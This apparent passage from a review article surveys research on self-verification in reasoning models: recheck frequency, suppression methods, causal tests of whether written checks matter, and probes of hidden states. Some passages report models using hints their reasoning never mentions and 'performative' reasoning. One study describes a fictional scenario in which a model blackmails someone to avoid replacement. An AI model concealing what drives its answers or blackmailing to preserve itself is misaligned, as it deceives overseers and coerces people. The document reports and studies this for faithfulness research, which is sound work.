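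This is well above the 2% or less that Kang and colleagues found for checks made after the first answer. The studies count different things, but checks may well be more useful while the solution is still in progress. In another analysis, Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems and had GPT-5 judge whether each one had found or corrected an error. About 30% had, an even higher share than in their first analysis. The two analyses used different problems and labelling instructions, so the share of useful rechecks evidently depends a good deal on how researchers choose and label them.

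### What does it cost to leave checks out?

If most checks only confirm the answer a model already has, developers could save computation by leaving them out. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise sentences that contain a candidate answer, and used it to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first such sentence. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers.

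A second small model reduced the loss in accuracy. It read only the problem and predicted whether reflection was likely to correct anything. If so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. Accuracy then fell by 2.9 points, and the model used 24.5% fewer tokens. A more cautious setting used 12.0% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

On AIME 2024, stopping at the first candidate answer lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, although reflection had added only 0.4 points there. The detector reads one sentence at a time, so it may sometimes have mistaken an intermediate value for an answer and stopped the model too early. Some of the difference could also be due to chance.

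Long and colleagues suppressed only the rechecks and left the rest of the trace in place. When a small classifier detected that a model was starting a recheck, they inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking and to move on. Suppressing every recheck this way shortened the traces of three models by 11 to 13% and lowered their average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The wording of the inserted sentence mattered, since a model sometimes started checking again after a bare "No need to check".

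A selective version did better. It suppressed a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar cases, drawn from the 10,000 collected rechecks, had been unnecessary. This made the traces about 8 to 9% shorter, while accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. Suppressing every recheck in Qwen3-8B's Math500 traces shortened them by 20.3% but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, although the paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 20.3% with no loss of accuracy. Selective suppression shortened the same traces by 16.8%.

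In June 2025, Liu, Shen and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied R1-Zero) introduced a simpler method in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They studied reflections that only affirm what came before, and found that models give a lower probability to the first word of these reflections than to the first word of others. When they restarted a model several times from the same point, it sometimes wrote "Wait" and sometimes continued the solution.

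Liu and colleagues blocked the word "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. This shortened the responses of five models by 8.4 to 18.7% and changed their average accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.7 points. They report the reductions at a threshold of 0.7 for three of the models and 0.9 for the other two, and they compared the thresholds on the same benchmarks they used to measure the result. This probably makes the method look a little better than it is. The models could also still check their work using words other than "wait".

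At regular intervals during a model's reasoning, Jiang and colleagues asked for its answer in four different wordings, with 12 samples for each. They stopped the reasoning once the answers agreed well enough. Across seven models and five benchmarks, stopping this way never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

| What the researchers left out | Model | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
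| Everything after the first candidate (Kang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −29.9% | −3.8 points |
| Everything after the first or third candidate (Kang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −24.5% | −2.9 points |
| All detected rechecks (Long and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −11.4% | −1.4 points |
| Rechecks of a kind that rarely helps (Long and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −8.6% | +0.5 points |
| "Wait" when its probability is below 0.9 (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B | −8.4% | −0.6 points |
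| Everything after the answer is stable (Jiang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | −44% | No change |

The studies used different sets of problems, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the first and last rows differ greatly. The first answer a model writes down may still be unsettled, and the text that follows sometimes changes it. Once the model gives the same answer however the question is asked, further reasoning seems to add almost nothing. This would explain why Jiang and colleagues could remove more text than Kang and colleagues without losing accuracy.

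### Why do traces full of checks make good training examples?

Kang and colleagues also wanted to know why training on long traces improves models if so much of the text only confirms an answer. They collected traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets, cutting the traces off at the first candidate answer for one set, the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written each trace then added a final answer. Each set had 28 million tokens. The set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 problems, while the set cut at the sixth covered only 3,405 because its traces were longer.

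The researchers fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. When Qwen3-8B wrote the traces, cutting them at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised the fine-tuned models' final accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace.

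Reflection accounted for about 30% of the gain with traces written by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for the Qwen3-8B traces. The total gain with the DeepSeek-R1 traces was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from better first answers and 1.15 from reflection.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the later parts of a trace show the student other ways to solve the same problem, which helps it get new problems right the first time. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it. The traces also limited what the students could learn about correction, because every trace repeated the right answer many times and most of the reflection in them had nothing to correct.

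A second experiment addresses this limitation. The researchers found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written one trace with a correction and another in which every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems came with the corrective trace. The proportion made no clear difference. After a wrong answer, a student's next answer was right only about 4 to 6% of the time, whichever set it was trained on.

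Wu and colleagues had a similar result with planted errors. Their models learned to correct those errors but did not become much better at correcting their own. The errors in Kang and colleagues' traces were natural, but the teacher made them, and the student may make mistakes in other places.

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found little sign that practice on a model's own errors works better, as Wu and colleagues had proposed it would. The training improved the first answers of a 7-billion-weight model by 7.7 points and those of a 32-billion-weight model by 4.6, but the contribution of reflection after the first answer grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Reinforcement learning may still have improved the checks made before the first answer, which this comparison can't separate from the rest of the solution.

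### Changing course and trying again

Sometimes a model reflects and abandons its approach instead of testing a result. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for such changes of strategy in more than a million traces, most of them from a small Qwen2.5 model during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o identified a change of strategy in about 6.3% of the traces. On mathematics problems, the small model was right in 14.4% of the traces with a change of strategy and 32.7% of those without.

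Much of this gap arises because models change strategy more often on problems they find hard. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem, the difference shrank from 18 points to about 8. Changing strategy may not cause the remaining gap, since a model may change strategy because the attempt is already going badly.

The researchers then had the model answer each problem again after a prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On Math500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second response turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. That is about 23% of the answers that were wrong at first and about 23% of those that were right. Accuracy improved because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Some of these changes could also have occurred if the model had tried again without being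 told to reconsider.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, included a plain retry for comparison. They gave eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a task with many possible answers, which was to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test uses trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

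Each model wrote four questions per session, or found trick questions from other sources. Three language models marked them, and a question failed if any of the three found that it copied an existing test question, lacked a tempting wrong answer or broke another rule. The model was then told which questions had failed. It wrote an explanation of the failures and advice for itself, then tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, so the models replaced about 27% of the failed questions with valid ones.

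Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85%) failed in the same way as the first. But a few kinds of failure were very common, and Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have produced a match about 75% of the time.

Asking the models to replace the failed questions without any reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice. Only the third, a written explanation of the failure, did better on average. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from trying again. However, the markers were only moderately reliable, and the models were told which questions had failed, whereas a model checking its own trace has to find the errors itself.

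### Proposing a check and carrying it out

All these measurements assume that a check took place. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, tested whether a prompt that demands checks produces them. The five models have 0.5 to 32 billion weights and no reasoning training. Yin asked them to evaluate three short reports, each with a flaw. In one, an app company claimed its users were extremely satisfied, based on a survey that 0.32% of them answered. Daily users made up 89% of the respondents but only 22% of all users.

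One prompt only asked for a conclusion. Another listed seven steps, including making a prediction, checking key results by a different method and stating the limits of the conclusion. Yin recorded whether a response had a section for predictions or limits, and whether the model carried out a diagnostic check, such as a new calculation. The table shows the results for the four larger models.

| Prompt | Had the section | Carried out a check |
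|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Seven steps | 60 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

The seven-step prompt changed the form of every response but did not make the models check more often. However, the experiment is small, and reports like these allow few calculations. The two AI models that rated the responses also disagreed about the seven-step prompt: one at first counted six executed checks, and the other counted one. After a review, the final count was one.

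Whether a response carried out a check did not determine how good its evaluation was. A response about a report on successful start-ups included no diagnostic check by Yin's definition, but it pointed out that the report should also have studied start-ups that failed. The one response to the seven-step prompt that carried out a check calculated a margin of error for the app's average rating. It got the margin slightly wrong, and even a correct margin would not have shown that the survey had mostly reached daily users.

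## Does the final answer depend on the written check?

To test whether a model relied on a check that passed, researchers change only the check in the trace and see whether the final answer changes. In the ticket problem, they could replace "12 × 25 + 7 × 15 = 405" with "12 × 27 + 7 × 14 = 406" and see whether the model still answers 25 adults and 15 children. If no such change affects the answer, the model didn't rely on the check.

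The method goes back to Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* predates today's reasoning models. They cut traces short and made the model answer immediately, and they replaced sentences with other text. Experiments like these test whether the text influences the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, point out that this differs from testing whether the text reflects the model's internal computation.

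The result also depends on how researchers obtain an answer after the change. They can make the model answer immediately, but then it has no further steps in which to act on what the check found. They can put the question and the changed trace into a new prompt, but then, as Jia and Mu note, the model can solve the problem again from the question. Or they can let the model continue from the changed line, but then it may correct the change.

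### Hints that the trace doesn't mention

Something can also influence the answer without appearing in the trace. In April 2025, Anthropic tested this by adding hints to questions, some correct and some deliberately wrong, and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

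The researchers limit their conclusion to tasks that a model can do without reasoning in text. A commenter on the same post adds that using a hint takes so little computation that the model can do it in a single pass through its layers. But for a long calculation, the model needs the written intermediate values.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined how a hint influences a model's answer when its reasoning never mentions the hint. They used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B choose the hinted wrong answer more often. For each question, they took a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first part of this trace, and let it continue 100 times.

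The model gave the hinted answer more often as researchers included more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint seems to have influenced many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. Something outside the trace can therefore make a model reconsider less, and a reader is unlikely to notice that a check is missing.

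### The True-Thinking Score

A test that changes only the written check can underestimate the check's influence, because the text before it may already determine the answer. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) addresses this by changing the earlier text as well. Researchers introduced it in October 2025 and extended it to larger models in 2026.

Let s be a sentence and C the part of the trace before it. The researchers make altered versions, s′ and C′, by shifting numbers by 1 to 3. If a sentence has no numbers, they delete it instead. They then make the model answer at once and record the probability P of y, the answer it originally gave:

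necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)
sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)
TTS = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Necessity measures how much the model's confidence drops when only the sentence is wrong. Sufficiency measures how much an intact sentence helps when the earlier text is wrong. The table gives hypothetical probabilities of the answer "25 adults and 15 children" for two checks, only one of which the model relies on.

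| Text before the check | Check | Check the model relies on | Decorative check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.940 | 0.978 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.600 | 0.104 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.100 | 0.100 |

For the first check, necessity is 0.04 and sufficiency is 0.50, so TTS is 0.27. For the second, necessity is 0.002 and sufficiency is 0.004, so TTS is 0.003. If the researchers had only run tests with the earlier text intact, both checks would have looked almost useless.

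The researchers scored traces from eleven open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights. Most sentences had low scores and a few had high ones. In Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, more than 30% of the steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored 0.005 or less, which means that altering one of them changes the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. High-scoring and low-scoring sentences alternated within a trace, although later sentences tended to score higher. The low-scoring sentences included checks, calculations and lines that introduced variables.

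About 12% of the self-verification steps in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those in a small Nemotron model's traces. In one example, a model had to find the side of an octagon made by cutting the corners off a square. It calculated 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.142 and gave 4.14 as the answer. Then it wrote "Wait, but let me compute", repeated the calculation with more decimal places and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

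When the researchers altered the numbers before low-scoring checks like this one, the model's answer became wrong, even though the intact check could contain enough information to correct it. The model followed the altered working instead of the check, so a low score here doesn't just mean that it already had the answer. However, the model had to answer immediately, without a chance to write that the two results disagreed.

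Scoring sentences one at a time can also mislead when a check takes several sentences. One model calculated that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8, then began checking this another way. The low-scoring passage ended with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The model had not yet multiplied by 80, so the check had not produced a number to compare with 8.

The scores are useful for shortening traces. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. After the researchers trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on its own shortened traces, the model wrote shorter traces with little effect on its accuracy.

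### Making a model use a check it had ignored

Venhoff and colleagues pushed base models towards kinds of reasoning by adding vectors to their hidden states. The developers of TTS used a similar technique to make a model use a sentence it would otherwise ignore. At a chosen layer, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of steps with scores of at least 0.9 (μ₁) and of steps with a score of zero (μ₀). The difference gives a direction:

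v = μ₁ − μ₀

They tested v on steps with planted errors. In one test, the model had ignored the error and answered correctly, and the researchers added v to the hidden states of that step. If the answer became wrong, they concluded that the model had started to use the step. In the other test, the model had followed the error and answered incorrectly, and they subtracted v to see whether the answer became right. The table shows how often adding or subtracting v changed the answer in these ways on MATH at the most effective layer, compared with a random vector of the same length.

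| Model | Right to wrong: adding v | Right to wrong: random vector | Wrong to right: subtracting v | Wrong to right: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The effect is clear for the Qwen model, but for the Llama model, subtracting v did little better than a random vector. In the first test, any wrong answer also counted as a success, not only the one that follows from the planted error, so some of the changes may have come from disrupting the model in general. Still, adding v increased the model's attention to the step by an average of 193%, which fits the researchers' interpretation.

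They then applied the method to real checks, choosing cases where the earlier text was wrong and the check was right, but the model followed the earlier text. Adding v to the check restored the correct answer in at most about 51% of these cases. This suggests that a model can fail to use a correct check in its input, and that changing its internal state can make it use the check. But random vectors corrected between 21% and 77% of the wrong answers in the earlier test, depending on the model and benchmark, so part of the 51% could come from disrupting the model's reliance on the faulty text.

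The experiment also suggests that the threshold of 0.005 may be too low. For the Nemotron model, a direction calculated from steps scoring below 0.03, instead of from high-scoring ones, had a negligible effect. The researchers infer that the model treats these steps much like steps that score zero. If so, the shares of self-verification steps scoring below 0.005 understate how many are decorative.

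### Letting the model write something else

Bogdan and colleagues measured influence without altering sentences by hand. They returned to the start of a sentence and let the model write the rest of the trace again, 100 times. They kept the attempts in which the new sentence had a different meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those from 100 attempts that kept the original sentence. If p(a) is the frequency of answer a without the sentence and q(a) its frequency with it, then

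importance = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a)), summed over all answers a.

A sentence that makes no difference has an importance of zero. If the model answers correctly in 90% of attempts with the sentence and 50% without it, and its other attempts all give the same wrong answer, the sentence's importance is about 0.51.

Sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt, including those that abandoned an earlier approach, were the most important. Self-checking sentences scored lower, and statements of the final answer scored lowest. When the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect instead. A calculation gives the model a result it can report immediately, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

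In one trace, a check did affect the answer. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits. To check this, it converted the number to decimal, which gave 419,430, and from that it got 19. It then rechecked the conversion and traced the discrepancy to the first 6, which is 110 in binary, not 0110. Attempts that included the sentence starting the conversion were far more likely to end in the right answer. Making the model answer immediately after that sentence did not reveal its importance, because the conversion had only just begun. The researchers classified the sentence as planning, so the low average for self-checking sentences leaves out some of what checks contribute.

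A check can also influence a trace without making it more accurate. In another problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 187 fours and 98 eights and got 89. The correct difference is 90, but the model had missed one of the 49 fours in the units place. Later it wrote "Wait, but just to be thorough" and rechecked the hundreds place. This sentence raised the probability of a later "Correct" by 43 percentage points and that of the final answer statement by 41. But the passages quoted in the study recheck the hundreds and the tens, where the model had made no mistake.

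Bogdan and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. Some heads focus on a few earlier sentences, and self-checking sentences were among those that received the most attention. Later text may therefore draw on checks even when the checks barely affect the final answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because attention doesn't prove influence and, as the researchers acknowledge, a sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it receives.

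In both the TTS measurements and the resampling experiments, many checking sentences had little influence on the answer. Neither result supports the claim that checks in general are decorative. Most self-verification steps in the two models had a TTS above 0.005, and Bogdan and colleagues left out the end of each trace, where the answer has settled and many checks only confirm it.

### Removing one sentence at a time

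TTS requires access to a model's probabilities, which most companies don't provide for their closed models. Another measure, Step-Level Reasoning Capacity (SLRC), published in March 2026, needs only the model's answers. Its developers asked 16 models to reason step by step in their visible responses. They then gave each model the question again, along with its reasoning minus one sentence, and asked for the answer. They repeated this for every sentence, and also tried giving the model each sentence alone with the question.

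In SLRC, necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that lead to the same answer on their own. The score combines them:

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing two of six sentences changes the answer and one sentence is enough by itself, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28.

OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 74 to 88% on five of six tasks. On grade-school mathematics, necessity was 91% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. SLRC's developers conclude that reinforcement learning makes models depend on their reasoning. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of their main examples, learned by copying traces from DeepSeek-R1, so its result doesn't support a claim about reinforcement learning specifically.

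The low figures may simply reflect the problem Jia and Mu warn about. Each new prompt includes the question, and a model that can solve it directly doesn't need the missing sentence. Some of the high figures are doubtful too. On a news-classification task, the program that extracted answers at first misread Claude Opus's responses, giving it 27% accuracy and 73% necessity. After the developers fixed the program, accuracy was 86% and necessity 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on the same task, 36% accuracy and 76% necessity, is close to Claude's before the correction and may come from the same kind of error.

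The measure doesn't separate checks from other sentences, so it adds only indirect evidence about checks. If removing a sentence changes DeepSeek-V3.2's answer in only 4% of cases, few of the model's checks can have been necessary for its answers, unless it wrote hardly any checks.

Experiments that alter or remove text can also make copying look like reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines traces that end with a line such as "The answer is X." When the researchers removed that line and kept all the reasoning, a 3-billion-weight model became almost 20 times less sensitive to changes near the end of the trace. When the last line gave a wrong answer after correct working, models with 3 to 7 billion weights gave that answer in 63 to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-weight model did so in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%. A check that ends by restating "25 adults and 15 children"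 may therefore seem to influence a small model only because the model copies the answer from it.

### Do models follow their traces more on hard problems?

Jia and Mu avoided the problem of a new prompt by having the model continue from a changed step. They took traces with correct answers, changed one step and deleted everything after it. Some changes altered a number or an arithmetic operation, while others added false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was right. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer.

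| Benchmark | Accuracy before any change | Wrong answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, but the pattern also appears within MMLU, where all questions have the same format. The share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on questions about global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that a model follows its written reasoning more closely when the task is hard for it.

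They attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to the task and only 0.8% to the type of change. But the type apparently can matter a good deal. In their own results on multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, changing the numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, while false claims did so in at most about 24%. If the type of change matters this much, experiments that alter numbers can't be compared directly with experiments that insert sentences.

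The TTS researchers found no such effect of difficulty, since the difficult AIME problems had about as many low-scoring steps as easier ones. The choice of models may explain some of the disagreement. The pattern Jia and Mu found was strongest in Gemma and weaker in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that the TTS researchers also used.

When a model still reached the right answer, Jia and Mu tried to determine whether it had silently ignored the change or explicitly corrected it. The share of cases classified as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave the AI model that classified the responses. Human reviewers agreed closely with each other, and when they disagreed with the AI model's original labels, they usually classified the case as silent. Automated labellers therefore can't reliably tell from the text alone whether a model skipped the changed line or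 noticed the error in it.

### When the same result appears several times

All of these experiments can miss a dependence when the trace repeats information. Suppose a trace contains "a = 25" in the solution, the check and a summary. If researchers remove one copy, the model can use another, so each copy looks unnecessary even though the final answer depends on the value. Similarly, in Dalton's study of carries, blocking one of two related sentences had little effect, but blocking both disrupted the answer.

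SLRC's developers argue that redundancy can't explain their lowest results. They reason that if a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, removing one sentence disrupts at most one, so necessity can't exceed 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity was 0.1% when it classified film reviews as positive or negative. They infer that redundancy would require at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible.

The inference is backwards. If necessity is at most 1/k, a necessity of 0.1% means that k is at most 1,000, which is compatible with two routes. With two complete and separate routes, removing any single sentence leaves one intact, so the measured necessity would be zero. The low figures therefore don't rule out redundancy.

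TTS deals with part of the problem by altering the text before the sentence, where the earlier copies are, and by making the model answer immediately, before it can write more copies. But it changes only the numbers in the earlier text, and the model can still use the question.

Macar and colleagues removed later copies instead. They deleted a sentence, let the model continue, and deleted the idea again whenever it returned. A sentence's resilience is the number of deletions needed. They then compared the final answers from traces in which the idea never came back with those from traces that contained the original sentence. They left earlier copies in place, so this method and TTS cover different parts of the trace.

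The researchers applied the method to a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. An ordinary resampling test gave all kinds of sentences roughly similar importance. When the researchers kept ideas from returning, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation still had almost no effect. Redundancy had hidden the influence of the planning sentences. A written check in mathematics could likewise have a hidden influence, or almost none.

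The same study suggests that artificial edits generally make a sentence's influence look smaller than it is. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on how often the models blackmailed, while those the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases preventing blackmail completely. A model may also treat a line with altered numbers as out of place, which would make the original line look less important than it was.

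### A sound check that only confirms

Even a perfect experiment could find that a good check has little influence on the final answer. If a model already gives 25 and 15 a probability of 98%, a correct substitution can raise it by at most 2 percentage points. Altering the check to contain a false sum doesn't solve this, because a model that uses the check should detect the error and keep its answer, and a model that ignores the check might keep its answer too. The two behave differently when the candidate answer is wrong, which is why other researchers plant errors and test whether the model corrects them.

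*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tries to answer this objection without changing the trace. The study tracked the probability of the model's answer through 1,704 steps from 314 responses. It had classified these steps as confabulated, meaning that they looked like reasoning but seemed to contribute nothing. The answer never changed during any of the steps, and its probability moved by less than 0.001 in 90.1% of them. The study argues that genuine checks would have led to a revision at least occasionally.

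This argument is weak if nearly all the answers were right, because sound checks would also have left them unchanged. The fact that the probability barely changed is better evidence, since a real test of an uncertain answer should usually affect the model's confidence. But the probability was already above 0.8 at two thirds of the steps, where a passed check has less room to raise it.

Researchers can also test what the check itself depends on. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a model's predictions throughout a trace depend on earlier steps in the way the text implies. In the ticket problem, the result of the substitution should depend on the numbers of adults and children. If researchers change these to 23 and 17, a model that does the sum should write 395. If it still writes 405, it probably copied the number from the question. This would show whether the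 model carried out the check, even when the check doesn't affect the final answer.

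## What happens inside a model while it checks?

A sound check leaves a correct answer unchanged, so some researchers have looked for evidence of checking in the model's hidden states instead of its text. They have tried to find out when the model arrives at an answer, whether its hidden states indicate that the answer is correct, and which parts of the model compare a result with the question.

### Probes, the logit lens and ablation

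Suppose a model working on the ticket problem has written "5a = 125, so a =". Researchers can train a probe on hidden states from many traces to predict the model's final answer.

The logit lens needs no training. Normally, a model converts only the hidden state of its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this final step to the hidden state h of an earlier layer:

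probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the hidden state, W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a middle layer already gives "25" a high probability, the model has a provisional answer that later layers may still change.

Ablation means disabling a part of the model, or deleting one kind of information from its hidden states, to see what goes wrong. If a model stops detecting that 395 differs from 405 when researchers switch off a component, the comparison depended on that component. In one test in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, researchers deleted the information that points to the right answer from the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Up to 55% of its answers to 20 logic puzzles switched between right and wrong. But ablation can also damage a model more generally. In one case in this test,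 the model just repeated "umpus", a fragment of the puzzle's invented words.

### When does the answer become readable?

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used three methods to predict a model's final answer from each point in its trace. The paper studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mainly requires recall, while the science questions in GPQA-Diamond usually take several steps.

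The first method was a probe that predicted the model's choice among the four options. The second was forced answering, which cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once. The third used a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text so far and named the option the original model was leaning towards, or "N/A" if the text gave no indication. Gemini was instructed not to solve the question itself.

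On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before the outside reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if it were undecided, even though its answer can already be read from its internal state. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, says in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word does not imply deception.

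To measure the gap, the researchers compared how fast the probe and the outside reader improved over a trace. A score of zero means they improved equally fast. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The difference between the two sets was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On MMLU-Redux, the answer was readable almost immediately in R1, but in the smallest tested model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion weights, it became readable mostly in the second half of the trace.

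The probe has to combine hidden states from the whole trace so far. Averaged over all positions, it predicted R1's answer to recall questions correctly 88% of the time. A simpler probe that saw only one token's hidden state was correct 32% of the time, not much better than guessing among four options. A more powerful probe might solve some of the questions itself instead of reading the model's answer, but forced answering gave similar results without any trained probe, so this is less of a concern.

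Still, an answer can be predictable before the model has decided on it. Someone who knows a good student can predict, before the student starts, that the student will solve the ticket problem correctly. When a well-calibrated probe gives an option a 90% probability, the model chooses something else about one time in ten.

### Do "wait" moments reflect doubt?

If models wrote "wait" only out of habit, the word should appear as often when the probe is confident as when it isn't. Boppana and colleagues had the outside reader mark the steps where a model corrected itself, had a new insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. They classed a response as confident if the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout. The table shows how many such moments occurred per 100 steps on MMLU-Redux.

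| Model | Confident responses | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.3 | 9.6 |

These moments were about twice as common in the less confident responses. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. But R1's overall rate of 3.8 per 100 steps implies that roughly 15% occurred in responses where the probe was confident throughout.

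Models did not reliably reconsider their answers after the probe's prediction changed. The researchers looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer, then checked whether the model reconsidered within the next ten steps. On recall questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a jump as at other times. On science questions, this pattern did not hold for R1, and GPT-OSS was less likely to reconsider after a jump. The results also changed considerably when the researchers used a different jump size or number of steps.

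So the frequency of "wait" is some evidence of how uncertain a whole response is, but a single "wait" is poor evidence that the model has just changed its mind. The difference in frequency could also arise if models learn to write "wait" more often on questions that look hard. These counts also largely leave out routine checks, because the outside reader was told to mark only genuine changes of course. A line such as "let me verify: 300 + 105 = 405, correct" would not normally count.

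### How much text can a confident probe save?

The researchers also stopped the trace as soon as the probe reached a set level of confidence, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. How much this shortens the trace depends on the confidence threshold, and the published summaries don't all use the same one. The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond without stating a threshold. The table combines the figures from the paper and from Goodfire that do have a stated threshold.

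| Model and questions | Threshold | Tokens saved | Accuracy relative to the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 95% | 68% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 95% | 33% | 101% |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 80% | 50% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 95% | 61% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS, science | 95% | 26% | 98% |

Most of the text written after the probe became confident did not affect accuracy, but some apparently did. When stopped early on recall questions, R1 lost about 3% of its correct answers and GPT-OSS lost about 5%. Goodfire notes that if accuracy is the only goal, it may be better for a model to keep reasoning even when it is confident.

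### Comparing the answer inside with the answer on the page

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026) examines when models commit to the correct answer as they reason. It covers nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion weights, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic, planning and science. After each step of a trace, the researchers used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if it was above 0.3. They also recorded whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text.

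Here is how the method would classify steps in the ticket problem, where the correct number of adults is 25:

| Probability of "25" inside the model | Has "25" appeared as an answer in the text? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | Yes | Agreement |
| Above 0.3 | No | Mismatch: the model is ahead of the text |
| 0.3 or less | Yes | Mismatch: the text is ahead of the model |
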